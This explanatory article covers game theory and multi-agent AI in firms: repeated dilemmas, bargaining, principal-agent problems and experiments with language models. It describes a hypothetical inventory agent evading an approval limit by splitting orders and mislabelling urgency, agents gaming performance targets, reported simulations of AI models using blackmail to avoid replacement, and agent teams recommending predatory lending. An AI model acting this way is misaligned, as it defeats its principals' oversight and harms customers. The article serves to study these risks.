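# Cooperation, defection and bargaining among AI agents with partly conflicting goals in organisations

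## Mixed-motive interaction and the basic games

A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools and messages. Firms use such agents to order stock, negotiate with suppliers, set prices and write code. Each agent acts for a person, department or firm, called its principal. Agents with different principals often interact when their interests only partly overlap. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent both lose if no sale goes through, but a higher price benefits the seller at the buyer's expense. Two departments' agents both need the firm to stay in business, but they compete for the same budget.

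Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its term "mixed-motive interaction" describes situations in which the parties gain from some joint outcomes but disagree about which is best, or can gain at each other's expense. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) set out the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Until then, the theory had dealt best with zero-sum games such as chess, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Schelling placed those at one end of a range and games of pure common interest, such as charades, at the other. In games of pure common interest, the players win or lose together and the only difficulty is understanding each other. His examples of what lies between include strikes, price wars and "maneuvering in a bureaucracy".

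He illustrated the range with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who are on separate trains, cannot communicate, and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. If Moriarty wins by choosing the same station as Holmes, and Holmes wins by avoiding him, the conflict is total. If both win a prize for meeting, wherever they meet, their interests coincide. If both win a prize for meeting, but Holmes's is larger at one station and Moriarty's at another, the game is mixed because both want to meet but they prefer different stations.

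Schelling also offered a geometrical test, which plots every possible outcome as a point, with one party's gain on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. In pure conflict all the points lie on a falling line, and in pure common interest on a rising one. A mixed game has at least one pair of outcomes joined by a rising line and at least one joined by a falling line. Schelling noted that two partners with identical preferences enter a mixed game as soon as one of them can threaten to spoil the work unless the other pays. So two agents with the same target can still have something to bargain over if either can hold up the other's work for a concession.

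### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two firms buy from the same suppliers, and each firm's purchasing agent keeps a record of late deliveries. Each agent starts with 1 point. An agent loses 1 point by preparing its record for the other firm and gains 2 by receiving the other firm's record. Both agents decide once, at the same time. Sending the record is cooperation, which means acting for both parties' joint benefit when another action would give the agent more immediately. Withholding it is defection, which means taking a private gain at the other party's expense. The first number in each cell goes to the agent that chooses the row.

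| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, the row agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other agent defects, the row agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting yields 1 point more whatever the other agent does, so it strictly dominates cooperating. The same holds for the other agent, so both defect and each gets 1.

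Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own. An agent that switches to cooperation by itself drops from 1 to 0, while in every other cell at least one agent can gain by switching to defection. Self-interested play leads to the only outcome in the table that allows a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from 1, 1 to 2, 2 would be such an improvement, but in the other three cells any change that raises one agent's score lowers the other's.

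This can happen even if neither agent misunderstands anything. In theory, talking beforehand does not help, because a promise to send the record does not change the payoffs. A commitment, meaning a binding limit on one's own later choices that others can rely on, would help. Contracts and mediators are two ways to provide one.

### Agreeing on which agreement

In other mixed-motive games, agents fail for a different reason. For example, the two firms may have agreed to exchange records and now need a common file format. The row agent's firm already uses format A, and the other firm uses format B.

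| | Other agent picks A | Other agent picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent picks B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Textbooks call this game Battle of the Sexes, after a story about a couple choosing an evening out. Neither format dominates, because each agent's best choice is whatever the other picks. Both matching cells are equilibria, so an agreement on either format needs no enforcement because neither agent gains by leaving it, but the agents disagree about which format to use. In a third equilibrium, each agent picks its own favourite with probability 2/3. They then choose different formats five times in nine, and each firm averages 2/3 of a point, less than the 1 point it would get by agreeing to the other's favourite.

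Without communication, people often settle such games by looking for an option that stands out. When Schelling asked people to name the same positive number as a partner, the most common choice was 1. Language models coordinate better in some games than in others. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short stories, each with the structure of a simple two-party game, and had 15 models play mostly against copies of themselves. In the Battle of the Sexes stories, the two copies chose the same option in 47% of cases, slightly less often than if each had tossed a coin, and individual models ranged from 23% to 68%. Where neither side cared which option they settled on, the copies matched in 80% of cases. Part of that success came from the models' tendency to choose the first option listed. In a version with explicit payoffs, accuracy fell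 by 10.5 percentage points when the researchers shuffled the order. Agents that see the same options in different orders could not use that cue to coordinate.

### When repetition sustains cooperation

Purchasing agents at two firms will probably deal with each other again, and an agent that expects further dealings has something to lose by defecting now. How much depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight the agent gives the next round relative to this one. δ reflects both the agent's impatience and the chance that the interaction ends. If an agent values future points as much as present ones, and each round is followed by another with probability 0.8, δ is 0.8 and the interaction lasts five rounds on average.

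Game theorists label the four payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma T (the temptation to defect on a cooperator, 3), R (the reward for mutual cooperation, 2), P (the punishment of mutual defection, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0). Suppose that each agent cooperates until somebody defects, and from then on defects for good. This strategy goes by the name of grim trigger. An agent facing it can compare two streams of points:

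- Cooperate throughout: R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)
- Defect now and face defection ever after: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperation is worth keeping up when the first is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

**δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**

For the payoffs in the table, this is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 1/2. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 points and defecting is worth 7. At δ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 2.9 and defecting about 3.4, so cooperation breaks down. The calculation is the same in every round because the agent always faces the same future. The threat is also credible, because once the other side defects for good, an agent can do no better than defect as well.

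The condition shows when cooperation can hold between agents that each expect the other to play this way, but it does not explain why they would expect this. Suppose an agent thinks that its counterpart either plays grim trigger or always defects. At δ = 0.8, grim trigger earns 4 points against a constant defector, while constant defection earns 5. Grim trigger has at least as high an expected payoff if the agent puts the chance that its counterpart plays grim trigger at 1/4 or more. At δ = 1/2, the agent has to be certain. Cooperation therefore requires less trust when the agents expect a longer relationship.

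The same calculation applies to price-fixing, a form of collusion, which is cooperation among agents that harms a third party such as customers. The background paper to the 2005 Nobel prize in economics, *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), considers n identical sellers that all charge the monopoly price. A seller that undercuts the others takes the whole market's profit for one period and earns nothing afterwards, so the agreement holds only if δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 1/2 for two sellers and 3/4 for four. Whether a firm should want its agents to sustain cooperation therefore depends on who is harmed by it.

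The argument fails if both agents know which round is the last. Suppose they know they will play exactly ten rounds. No later round depends on what they do in round ten, so both defect there whatever happened before. Nothing done in round nine can then change round ten, so both defect in round nine as well, and so on back to the start. But David Kreps and three co-authors showed in 1982 that a small doubt about the other side's payoffs can sustain cooperation through most of a long game, with defection starting near the end. Abraham Neyman showed in 1999 that cooperation can also survive if the length of the game is not common knowledge.

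Experimenters who want to test the standard theory therefore keep the agents from knowing which round will be the last. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation among language models, used the payoffs in the table above and gave each round a 0.8 probability of being followed by another. By contrast, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, told pairs of agents that their prisoner's dilemma would last ten rounds. The textbook prediction is then defection in every round, but the models' average cooperation rates ranged from 27% to 91%, depending on the model and the size of the payoffs. The repeated-game condition cannot explain this cooperation. Habits the models picked up in training might explain it, as might doubt about the other side's motives.

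Repetition also does not single out mutual cooperation. Robert Aumann proved in 1959 that when a game repeats forever and the players care about their long-run average payoffs, equilibrium play can produce any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player at least what it can secure alone. This result is called the folk theorem because game theorists believed it before anyone had published a proof. Later versions cover players who discount the future but are patient enough.

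In the records example, each agent can secure 1 point a round by always defecting. Any mixture of the four outcomes that gives both agents an average of at least 1 is therefore possible in equilibrium. The agents might cooperate every time and average 2 each, or take turns exploiting each other and average 1.5. One agent might defect in every third round while the other always cooperates, which gives averages of 2⅓ and 1⅓. The exploited agent accepts this because refusing would leave it with 1. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and Tewolde and colleagues point out that this remains true when contracts or mediators are available. A repeated prisoner's dilemma therefore resembles the dispute over file formats, in that many arrangements are stable and the agents rank them differently.

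All of this assumes that each agent sees what the other did. Suppose instead that records are sometimes corrupted, so that with probability ε a round of mutual cooperation looks to both agents like a defection and triggers the punishment. A false alarm then ends cooperation just as the end of the relationship would, and the condition becomes δ(1 − ε) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With ε at 10%, the threshold for δ rises only from 0.5 to about 0.56. The greater harm is that false alarms occur about once in ten rounds, and after the first, two agents that never defected punish each other permanently. Undetected defections raise the threshold more. If only half of defections are detected and there are no false alarms, δ has to be at least 2/3.

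Shorter punishments do less harm after a false alarm, but they also deter less, and no punishment length removes both problems. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* lists other conditions that make cooperation harder to sustain: many players, infrequent contact, a high chance that the interaction stops for outside reasons, and delays before players see what the others did.

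### Dividing a surplus

Two parties who can both gain from a deal still have to agree on how to divide the gain. Suppose a part costs a seller $60 to make and is worth $100 to a buyer. The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails, which here is nothing. The surplus, the total gain from a deal over the disagreement point, is $40. Both are better off with a sale at any price between $60 and $100, and a price of $80 splits the surplus evenly.

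If the buyer can also get the same part from another supplier for $90, it gains $10 by walking away, so its disagreement point rises to $10. The surplus from dealing with the first seller shrinks to $30, and an even split puts the price at $75. The buyer then gains $25 in all and the seller $15. John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution gives the same answer by picking the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement points.

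Real bargainers do not have to accept an even split, and Schelling studied how they tilt it in their favour. His best-known point is that a party can gain by worsening its own options. If the buyer's principal forbids its agent to pay more than $65, and the seller believes that nobody will lift the limit, the seller must choose between a $5 profit and nothing. But if the seller's agent also has strict orders not to go below $85, the two cannot agree, and the $30 surplus is lost. A spending cap in an agent's instructions puts this pressure on the other side only if the other side knows about the cap and believes it is final.

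In this example both parties know the $60 and the $100. If each figure is private information, meaning only one party knows it, each side has a reason to misstate its own, and bargaining can use up or lose the surplus.

### What an agent's goal is

The numbers in these tables stand for everything a party cares about. The Nobel background paper states this assumption in a footnote to its prisoner's dilemma, explaining that if the payoffs are only money, a rational player might cooperate out of concern for the other's income. The assumption needs more care with language models than with people, because the models' payoffs are usually just text.

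*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) prints a typical prompt. It describes ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, lists the points for each combination of moves, and gives the model the goal to "maximize your total points over all rounds". A second version keeps the numbers but renames the moves as cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. In standard game theory, the renaming is irrelevant. But the model never receives any points. It responds to the whole prompt, including the names of the moves, and its reply depends on both the stated objective and the dispositions it acquired from human writing and from later tuning towards helpful and harmless answers.

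Such a disposition can change which game the agent is in. In *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) write a mixed-motive agent's payoff as α times its private payoff plus (1 − α) times a payoff that the group shares. In the records example, cooperating costs an agent 1 point in private and raises the sum of both agents' points by 1. If that sum is the shared payoff, an agent with α below 1/2 does best by cooperating whatever the other does, so it faces no dilemma, though an observer who trusts the table would call it naive.

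The prompted objective does affect how models play. Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points, and in single-round dilemmas the five more recent ones defected nearly every time. The oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated in about half of its decisions in most of the games. Similarly, when Cobben and colleagues showed models only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, the models chose defection, the equilibrium choice, about 91% of the time on average. When the same games were presented as stories, both sides cooperated in 47% of cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 2% (Grok 4.1 Fast) to 98% (Claude Opus 4.5). The stories concern matters such as limits on autonomous weapons, so a cooperative answer may reflect what a model has learned to recommend about weapons more than any attitude to the other player.

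Rewording does not always have such a large effect. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) recast a game about contributions to a common fund as a community project with the same rules. Llama-3.3-70B still contributed heavily, and o1-mini contributed somewhat more than before but still tended to hold back. This suggests that models have different dispositions that persist when the wording changes, but the reworded version was run only once.

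The clearest evidence that stated payoffs may not drive behaviour comes from Han and colleagues, who multiplied every payoff by the same constant, from 0.01 to 1,000. This does not change how the moves compare, so an agent that chose moves only by their payoffs would play the same way. They ran 10,000 ten-round games with five commercial models, in five languages. Cooperation rates changed in all five models, often in opposite directions from one model to another. The difference between the lowest and highest rate was 8 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64 for Grok 4.20.

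Each agent also had a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more under the selfish persona, and two of them, Qwen3 and Grok, also did so at the larger scales. Han and colleagues do not claim to know why. Their game states its payoffs as penalties to minimise, which may confuse some models, and the Arabic and Chinese prompts wrongly speak of maximising a reward. That error cannot explain the effect of scale, since four of the five models reacted most strongly to scale in English. Several of the models are small, cheap versions, and larger ones may respond more consistently. Still, a principal that writes "be cooperative" into an agent's instructions cannot assume that the agent will cooperate more.

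## Two agents in one firm with conflicting targets

A firm can create conflict between its own agents by giving each department's agent a separate target. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe how this might happen at a retailer. They wrote for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and addressed organisations that control every agent they run. They argue that such conflicts are one of six ways a group of individually sound agents can fail under common control.

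The retailer in their example has an inventory agent, whose target is to have products available when customers order them, and a cash-flow agent, whose target is to minimise the money tied up in unsold stock. One product occasionally sells out, so the inventory agent increases its reorders to keep a three-month buffer. The buffer ties up cash in slow-moving goods, and the cash-flow agent starts delaying purchase orders. The inventory agent detects the delays and marks all its orders "critical" to force them through. The cash-flow agent then requires the chief financial officer's approval for any order over $10,000. In response, the inventory agent splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999.

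The firm loses its bulk discounts. It runs out of stock when the delays succeed and overstocks when the priority orders get through. Profitability collapses, although both agents technically meet their targets. Both could plausibly do so only if the targets are loose enough, for example if the inventory agent needs 95% availability averaged over all products. The scenario is hypothetical, and Reid and colleagues point out that firms have reputational reasons not to publish real failures.

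Better communication would not settle this dispute, because the inventory and cash-flow agents each already have information on what the other is doing and use it to get round the other's last move. Communication would help in another of their examples, where a retailer's inventory agent orders large numbers of games consoles to meet a surge in demand while its pricing agent raises the price by 250% and ends the surge. Either agent could have avoided the loss by checking what the other was about to do.

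The split orders also show why checking transactions one at a time can miss the problem. In *EAIR*, a toolkit for studying how agents in a firm interact, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built a simulated customer-service department with a similar weakness. Five agents with different roles, such as support and billing, can each compensate the same customer up to a local limit. The total can exceed the firm's cap for one customer even when every payment is within its limit. Ma and colleagues call this "KPI gaming", after the key performance indicators that firms use as targets. But the service agents can exceed the cap without any of them trying to, whereas the inventory agent splits its orders to avoid the approval rule.

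### What the dispute costs the firm

Suppose the retailer holds q weeks of stock. In this invented example, storage and tied-up cash cost it 2q thousand dollars a month, and lost sales cost it 18/q thousand. Its total monthly cost, in thousands of dollars, is 2q + 18/q.

| Weeks of stock | Holding cost | Cost of lost sales | Firm's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
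| 5 | 10 | 3.6 | 13.6 |
| 9 | 18 | 2 | 20 |

The total is lowest at q = 3, where its slope, 2 − 18/q², is zero. An inventory agent scored only on lost sales would push stock up to 9 weeks, if that is the most the warehouse can hold. A cash-flow agent scored only on holding costs would push it down to 1 week, if that is the least the shop can operate with. Either way, the firm pays 20 instead of 12.

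Now suppose neither agent wins, and stock is at 1 week half the time and at 9 weeks the other half. The average is 5 weeks, but the firm still pays 20, compared with 13.6 if it held a steady 5 weeks. Sales lost while stock is low far outweigh the few extra sales gained while it is high.

These swings give the two agents a common interest in keeping stock steady. When stock is steady, any change in its level that helps one agent hurts the other. But when stock swings between the extremes, holding costs and lost sales each average 10. A steady 4 weeks would cut holding costs to 8 and lost sales to 4.5, so both agents would score better. The same is true of any steady level between 1.8 and 5 weeks, and the firm's total cost in that range would never exceed 13.6. Both agents would therefore gain from agreeing on a level in that range, but they disagree about which one.

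The agents might not choose the stock level that is best for the firm. If the swings are the disagreement point, Nash's bargaining solution picks the q that maximises (10 − 2q)(10 − 18/q), which is 3 and happens to be the firm's best level. But suppose the cash-flow agent is better at obstruction and can keep stock at 1 week for three-quarters of the time. Without a deal, holding costs would then average 6 and lost sales 14. Nash's solution moves to just under 2 weeks, and the firm pays about 13.1. The bargain shifts because one agent can do more damage to the other, even though the firm's costs at each stock level are unchanged.

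### Charging for stock

The firm could instead change how it scores the inventory agent. If it charges that agent 2 for every week of stock, the agent's cost becomes 18/q + 2q, which is the firm's total cost, and the agent chooses 3 weeks. The inventory agent also no longer has a reason to split orders. The firm still has to take away the cash-flow agent's power to delay purchases, because that agent still meets its target best at 1 week.

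The charge is an internal price, and it works only if it is about right. At a price of p per week, the inventory agent chooses to hold √(18/p) weeks of stock. It holds 6 weeks at a price of 0.5 and 1.5 weeks at a price of 8. The firm pays 15 in both cases, 25% more than it needs to. If the price is half or double the correct one, the firm pays only about 6% extra. The firm also has to put a dollar value on lost sales, because a product availability score is a percentage and the charge is in dollars.

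Someone has to tell the firm that the right price is 2. The cash-flow agent may know the most about storage and borrowing costs, but it benefits if the price is too high. Human managers have the same conflict of interest. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Bargaining Costs, Influence Costs, and the Organization of Economic Activity*, imagine a division head who wants a newly acquired division to buy supplies from his own. His price is unattractive because it covers his average cost, but he argues that the firm would still gain because the marginal cost of producing a little more is low. He may be right, but he would make the same argument even if he were wrong, so head office has to spend time checking it.

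### Hidden action and hidden information

Economists would call the retailer's difficulty a principal-agent problem. A principal delegates work to an agent that has different goals and knows things the principal does not. The principal may be unable to see what the agent does once it has the job, which is called hidden action or moral hazard. Or the agent may have relevant knowledge before the job starts, as the seller of a defective used car does, which is called hidden information or adverse selection. When the inventory agent marks everything "critical", it takes advantage of knowing better than anyone else which orders are urgent. It relies on the finance department looking at each purchase separately when it splits an order.

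*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses the example of a gold miner to illustrate the usual remedy for hidden action, a bonus tied to results. The employer can see what the miner finds but not how hard he works. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good find from 1/3 to 2/3. With a fixed wage, the miner has no reason to work hard, and the employer can expect $1,000. With a $100 bonus for a good find, working hard raises the miner's expected pay by about $33. If the effort costs him no more than that, he works hard, and the employer's expected profit rises to about $1,433 after paying the bonus.

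The bonus is a transfer rule, which attaches rewards or penalties to outcomes. A principal can also use a decision rule, which restricts the possible outcomes. The retailer's $10,000 approval limit is a decision rule, and the inventory agent found a way round it. The charge for stock is a transfer rule, and it removes the agent's reason to evade the limit.

Rauba and colleagues argue that this theory fits systems in which one language model gives tasks to others. The supervising model cannot see everything the others have read, because each model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. It also cannot interpret their internal calculations and may never see their reasoning. The theory also requires conflicting goals, and as evidence for these they rely mainly on experiments in which models pursued goals that nobody had explicitly given them, such as avoiding replacement. The theory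 could apply to the retailer example even if its agents have no such goals, because the firm itself gave them conflicting targets.

### Influence costs

Milgrom and Roberts argue that a central authority does not always make a firm more efficient, because people inside the firm will try to sway any authority that has discretion. They call the resulting losses influence costs, which arise even when the people in charge are honest and intelligent.

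Some of the loss is the time and effort employees spend withholding or distorting information, or polishing their credentials instead of doing their current jobs. Further losses come from the bad decisions that follow. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of the US Congress, which depends on the military for information about military spending. Congress knows that the information may be slanted but cannot work out by how much. Precautions cause losses too, since a rule that limits lobbying will sometimes block a good decision. All three kinds of loss occur at the retailer: the inventory agent mislabels its orders, the wrong orders get priority, and the approval limit eliminates the bulk discounts.

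Milgrom and Roberts argue that a firm often cannot commit itself to ignoring attempts at influence. For example, it might promise to promote its most productive worker to encourage hard work. When the time comes, it will prefer to promote whoever is best qualified for the new job, and workers who foresee this will spend their time on their qualifications. The retailer could likewise announce that it will ignore the word "critical", but some orders really are critical, and it will want to let those through when they arrive.

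Firms can limit lobbying by giving managers less to gain from it. Milgrom and Roberts cite universities that make each school live on its own revenue, so that complaining to the centre brings in less money. They also cite Japanese firms, where small pay differences and promotion by seniority gave employees less reason to lobby. Each arrangement has drawbacks, such as putting less qualified people in important jobs. Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, argues that rigid practices which look inefficient can be the best response to lobbying. An approval limit that seems crude may therefore be worth keeping, though the retailer's was easy to evade.

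Promises not to interfere can fail as well. In the 1980s the conglomerate Tenneco bought Houston Oil and Minerals and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston paid its key people large production bonuses, but a Tenneco executive insisted on the same pay standard for everyone. Within a year Houston had lost 34% of its managers and 25% of its exploration staff. Milgrom and Roberts think mistaken intervention and internal politics are the most likely explanation, but the case does not show how much each contributed.

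### Employees and software agents

These theories assume that people care about their pay, their careers and how hard they work. In *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes*, Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992) model firms with several units and find that the prospect of layoffs creates extra influence costs. An AI purchasing agent has no salary or career to protect, so this motive mostly disappears. It may not disappear entirely, since Rauba and colleagues cite simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Even without that motive, a target in an agent's instructions can be enough to make it behave like a lobbying manager.

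Ordinary business language in an agent's instructions can change what it does. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports that telling models to maximise profitability made them more permissive when profit conflicted with safety. An equally forceful instruction in favour of safety produced no comparable shift. The paper describes the models as developing ways to suppress inconvenient information. If that holds more widely, a firm can create a hidden-information problem just by stating its commercial goal.

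It is less clear that models respond to incentives exactly as the theory requires. Rauba and colleagues argue that treating models as rational maximisers is often more reasonable than treating people that way, because developers train and deploy models to optimise objectives, but their paper doesn't test this experimentally. Han and colleagues found evidence against it in experiments where multiplying every payoff by the same number changed how often models cooperated. A rational inventory agent facing costs of 2q and 18/q should hold the same stock if the firm multiplies both by 100. A firm would have to test whether its own agent does this before relying on it.

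Experiments partly support the theory. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which models acting as principals chose between contracts based on incentives, trust or bonuses. The models favoured enforceable incentives over trust, and more deliberation brought their behaviour closer to the theoretical prediction. The paper also describes an online shopping experiment by Phelps and Ranson (2023), in which a model's earlier training sometimes overrode its user's preferences. Human employees may also have principles that a bonus cannot change.

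The comparison with a labour contract is loose in another way. The miner keeps his bonus and can refuse the job, whereas an agent's bonus is only a number in its instructions or training. Rauba and colleagues concede that a contract is ill-defined for language models. They suggest treating a model's public release as the start of the contract, so that a model that conceals its goals before release resembles the used-car seller. This makes sense for the company that develops a model, but it leaves the retailer's contract with its inventory agent undefined.

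Firms can monitor AI agents more closely than the employers in textbooks can monitor their workers, because they can log every order and message an agent sends. A search for repeated $9,999 purchases from one supplier would reveal the split orders. Rauba and colleagues argue that someone still has to read the logs, and that monitoring stops being practical once it takes longer than the task. They are right about open-ended work, but a purchasing ledger is easy to search. Logs are less useful for uncovering hidden information, since a record that the agent called an order critical does not show whether it was.

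Firms can also change an agent's goal very easily. A manager whose pay depends on availability may resist a new pay scheme or resign, while the retailer could immediately give both its agents the formula 2q + 18/q. However, Reid and colleagues point out that an agent is not accountable for its actions as an employee is. The threat of dismissal or prosecution that deters a manager from evading an approval limit may have little effect on an agent, so someone else has to answer for what it does.

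### A shared goal with divided work

Giving every agent the same goal would end the dispute over stock, but it would not solve every problem of having several agents. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams that shared one business goal. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models used in the main experiments. They excluded agents that compete with each other, so their results show the effects of dividing work among agents whose interests are not opposed.

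They set 12 tasks in which the business goal conflicted with ethics. Ten went to a simulated consultancy, where agents with roles such as research director or web-search intern exchanged emails and one wrote a proposal for the client. Each of these ten tasks drew on a real US federal enforcement case. The other two went to a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among coding agents. One task was to recommend the news articles that would attract the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

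A language model graded the consultancy's proposals for business value and for consistency with the published principles Anthropic uses to train Claude. The researchers scored the software on objective measures, such as the share of sepsis cases it missed. They converted all scores to a 0 to 1 scale and ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, for two versions of Claude.

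| Task | Opus 4.1: business | Opus 4.1: ethics | Opus 4.5: business | Opus 4.5: ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

In one consultancy task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans and noted that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and members of certain minorities. A single Opus 4.1 agent refused to target them and proposed a programme to improve customers' finances. A team of Opus 4.1 agents proposed targeting areas where households earned less than $45,000, with loans designed to lead to refinancing. The team also planned to document the bank's reasons in case regulators asked. In a blog summary of the work, Shen and colleagues scored the single agent 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on this task, and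 the team 0.8 and 0.35.

Refusals explain only part of the difference. A single agent that refuses gets a perfect ethics score, and single agents refused more often. On the original seven-point scale, the ethics gap for Opus 4.1 was 2.92 points, and it was still 2.27 after the researchers removed the refusals. Crowdworkers, who were not experts in ethics or law, also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from a team. They gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72. The model grader's averages for the same proposals were 0.42 and 0.85, so the human raters also found a gap, though a somewhat smaller one.

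The transcripts suggest how the gap arose. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did those jobs without considering whether the proposal was acceptable. Agents with broader roles sometimes objected, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped including those agents. On the software team, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. A single agent saw the whole task and usually discussed the ethical problem. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on a qualitative analysis of transcripts, and the paper reports no experiments that isolate each cause.

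The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5 it nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same for news recommendations. Claude Sonnet 4 showed large gaps, as Opus 4.1 did. GPT-4.1 did not, because its single agents also gave unethical advice. GPT-5-mini's teams did worse on business goals, partly because the agents often failed to format their emails correctly. The results show that a team can behave worse than its members would alone. But all five models date from 2025 and the tasks were chosen to contain a conflict between profit and ethics, so the results do not measure how often this happens in ordinary work.

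An informal simulation on a blog, Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, produced a similar failure in a company's records. Five agents with roles such as finance and engineering dealt with a customer's outage. Each recorded the cause in terms that suited its own job, and the next agent built on that version. The company's system eventually showed the outage clock as stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to entitle the customer to a credit. Clear evidence reached all five agents in the fifth round, but none corrected the record. A single agent given the same scenario did not make the mistake. However, the author tried several scenarios in which the team behaved well before finding ones in which it failed, so the experiment shows only that such failures can happen.

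Shen and colleagues came closest to testing conflicting interests when they assembled 90 different consultancies and told some of the agents to ignore ethics. Team structure and size made little difference, but the share of agents given this instruction mattered. No mixed team achieved one of the best available combinations of business value and ethics, and adding a few such agents to an ordinary team lowered its ethics score without a proportionate business gain. Those agents still worked for the same client as their teammates, so they disagreed about methods rather than about who should gain.

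If the retailer's two agents shared a cost formula, they would have no reason to fight over stock levels, but they would consider only the costs in the formula. If the firm also has a rule against buying from unsafe factories, an agent that sees only prices and quantities may order from one anyway. The firm would have to put the rule in the instructions of every agent that can place an order, or have the purchasing system block those factories.

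## Language models in repeated dilemmas and shared-resource games

A retailer can change the targets of its own agents but not those of a supplier's agent. When agents work for different firms, cooperation depends partly on how the underlying models respond to each other from one interaction to the next. Researchers have studied this since 2023, mostly by having models play simple games many times.

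Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 144 two-player games of ten rounds each. The researchers called the options F and J, described only the payoffs, and allowed a one-token answer, which left no room for reasoning. A model's score was its own points as a share of the most it could have earned. By this measure, the models did well in prisoner's dilemmas and in games where both players preferred the same outcome. They did worse when they had to accept an outcome the other player preferred.

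### One defection and no forgiveness

GPT-4 earned its good scores in the prisoner's dilemma mainly by defecting. Akata and colleagues paired it with a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the first defection, much like the grim trigger strategy. Changing the order of the options, their labels or the units of the payoffs did not change this behaviour.

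An agent scores more against this partner by holding a grudge. With the payoffs from the records example, an agent that cooperates once and then defects nine times earns 27 points, and its partner earns 3. If the agent forgave the partner at once, it would earn 18 and the partner 21. GPT-4 also defected in every round when the researchers told it in advance that the partner would defect only once. But when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it went back to cooperating in round three. A firm whose suppliers sometimes send corrupted records might therefore want to mention this in its agent's instructions.

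GPT-4's inflexibility did lower its score in Battle of the Sexes, the game behind the dispute over file formats. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns, so Akata and colleagues wrote a program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 kept choosing the option with the higher payoff for itself. With the file-format payoffs, doing this against the program earns 10 points over ten rounds, whereas taking turns would earn each side 15.

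When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's next move, it was right from round five onwards. When they asked for a prediction before each choice, it began to take turns in round six. These results come from one 2023 model that had to answer without reasoning, so they are a poor guide to current models. But they show that a model can predict its partner's moves correctly and still not act on the prediction.

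### Sharing a lake

Firms' agents often share a resource, such as a budget or a computing cluster, with more than one other agent. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim to study this kind of sharing. In its fishing version, five copies of the same language model share a lake and fish in it for up to 12 months. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time, then see what everyone took and discuss it.

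The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. The fish remaining at the end of each month double, but if the stock falls below 5 tons it never recovers. If the month starts with h tons and the agents take x, the next month starts with 2(h − x) tons, capped at 100. The stock does not shrink as long as 2(h − x) ≥ h, so the agents can safely take up to half of it. From a full lake that is 50 tons, or 10 tons each.

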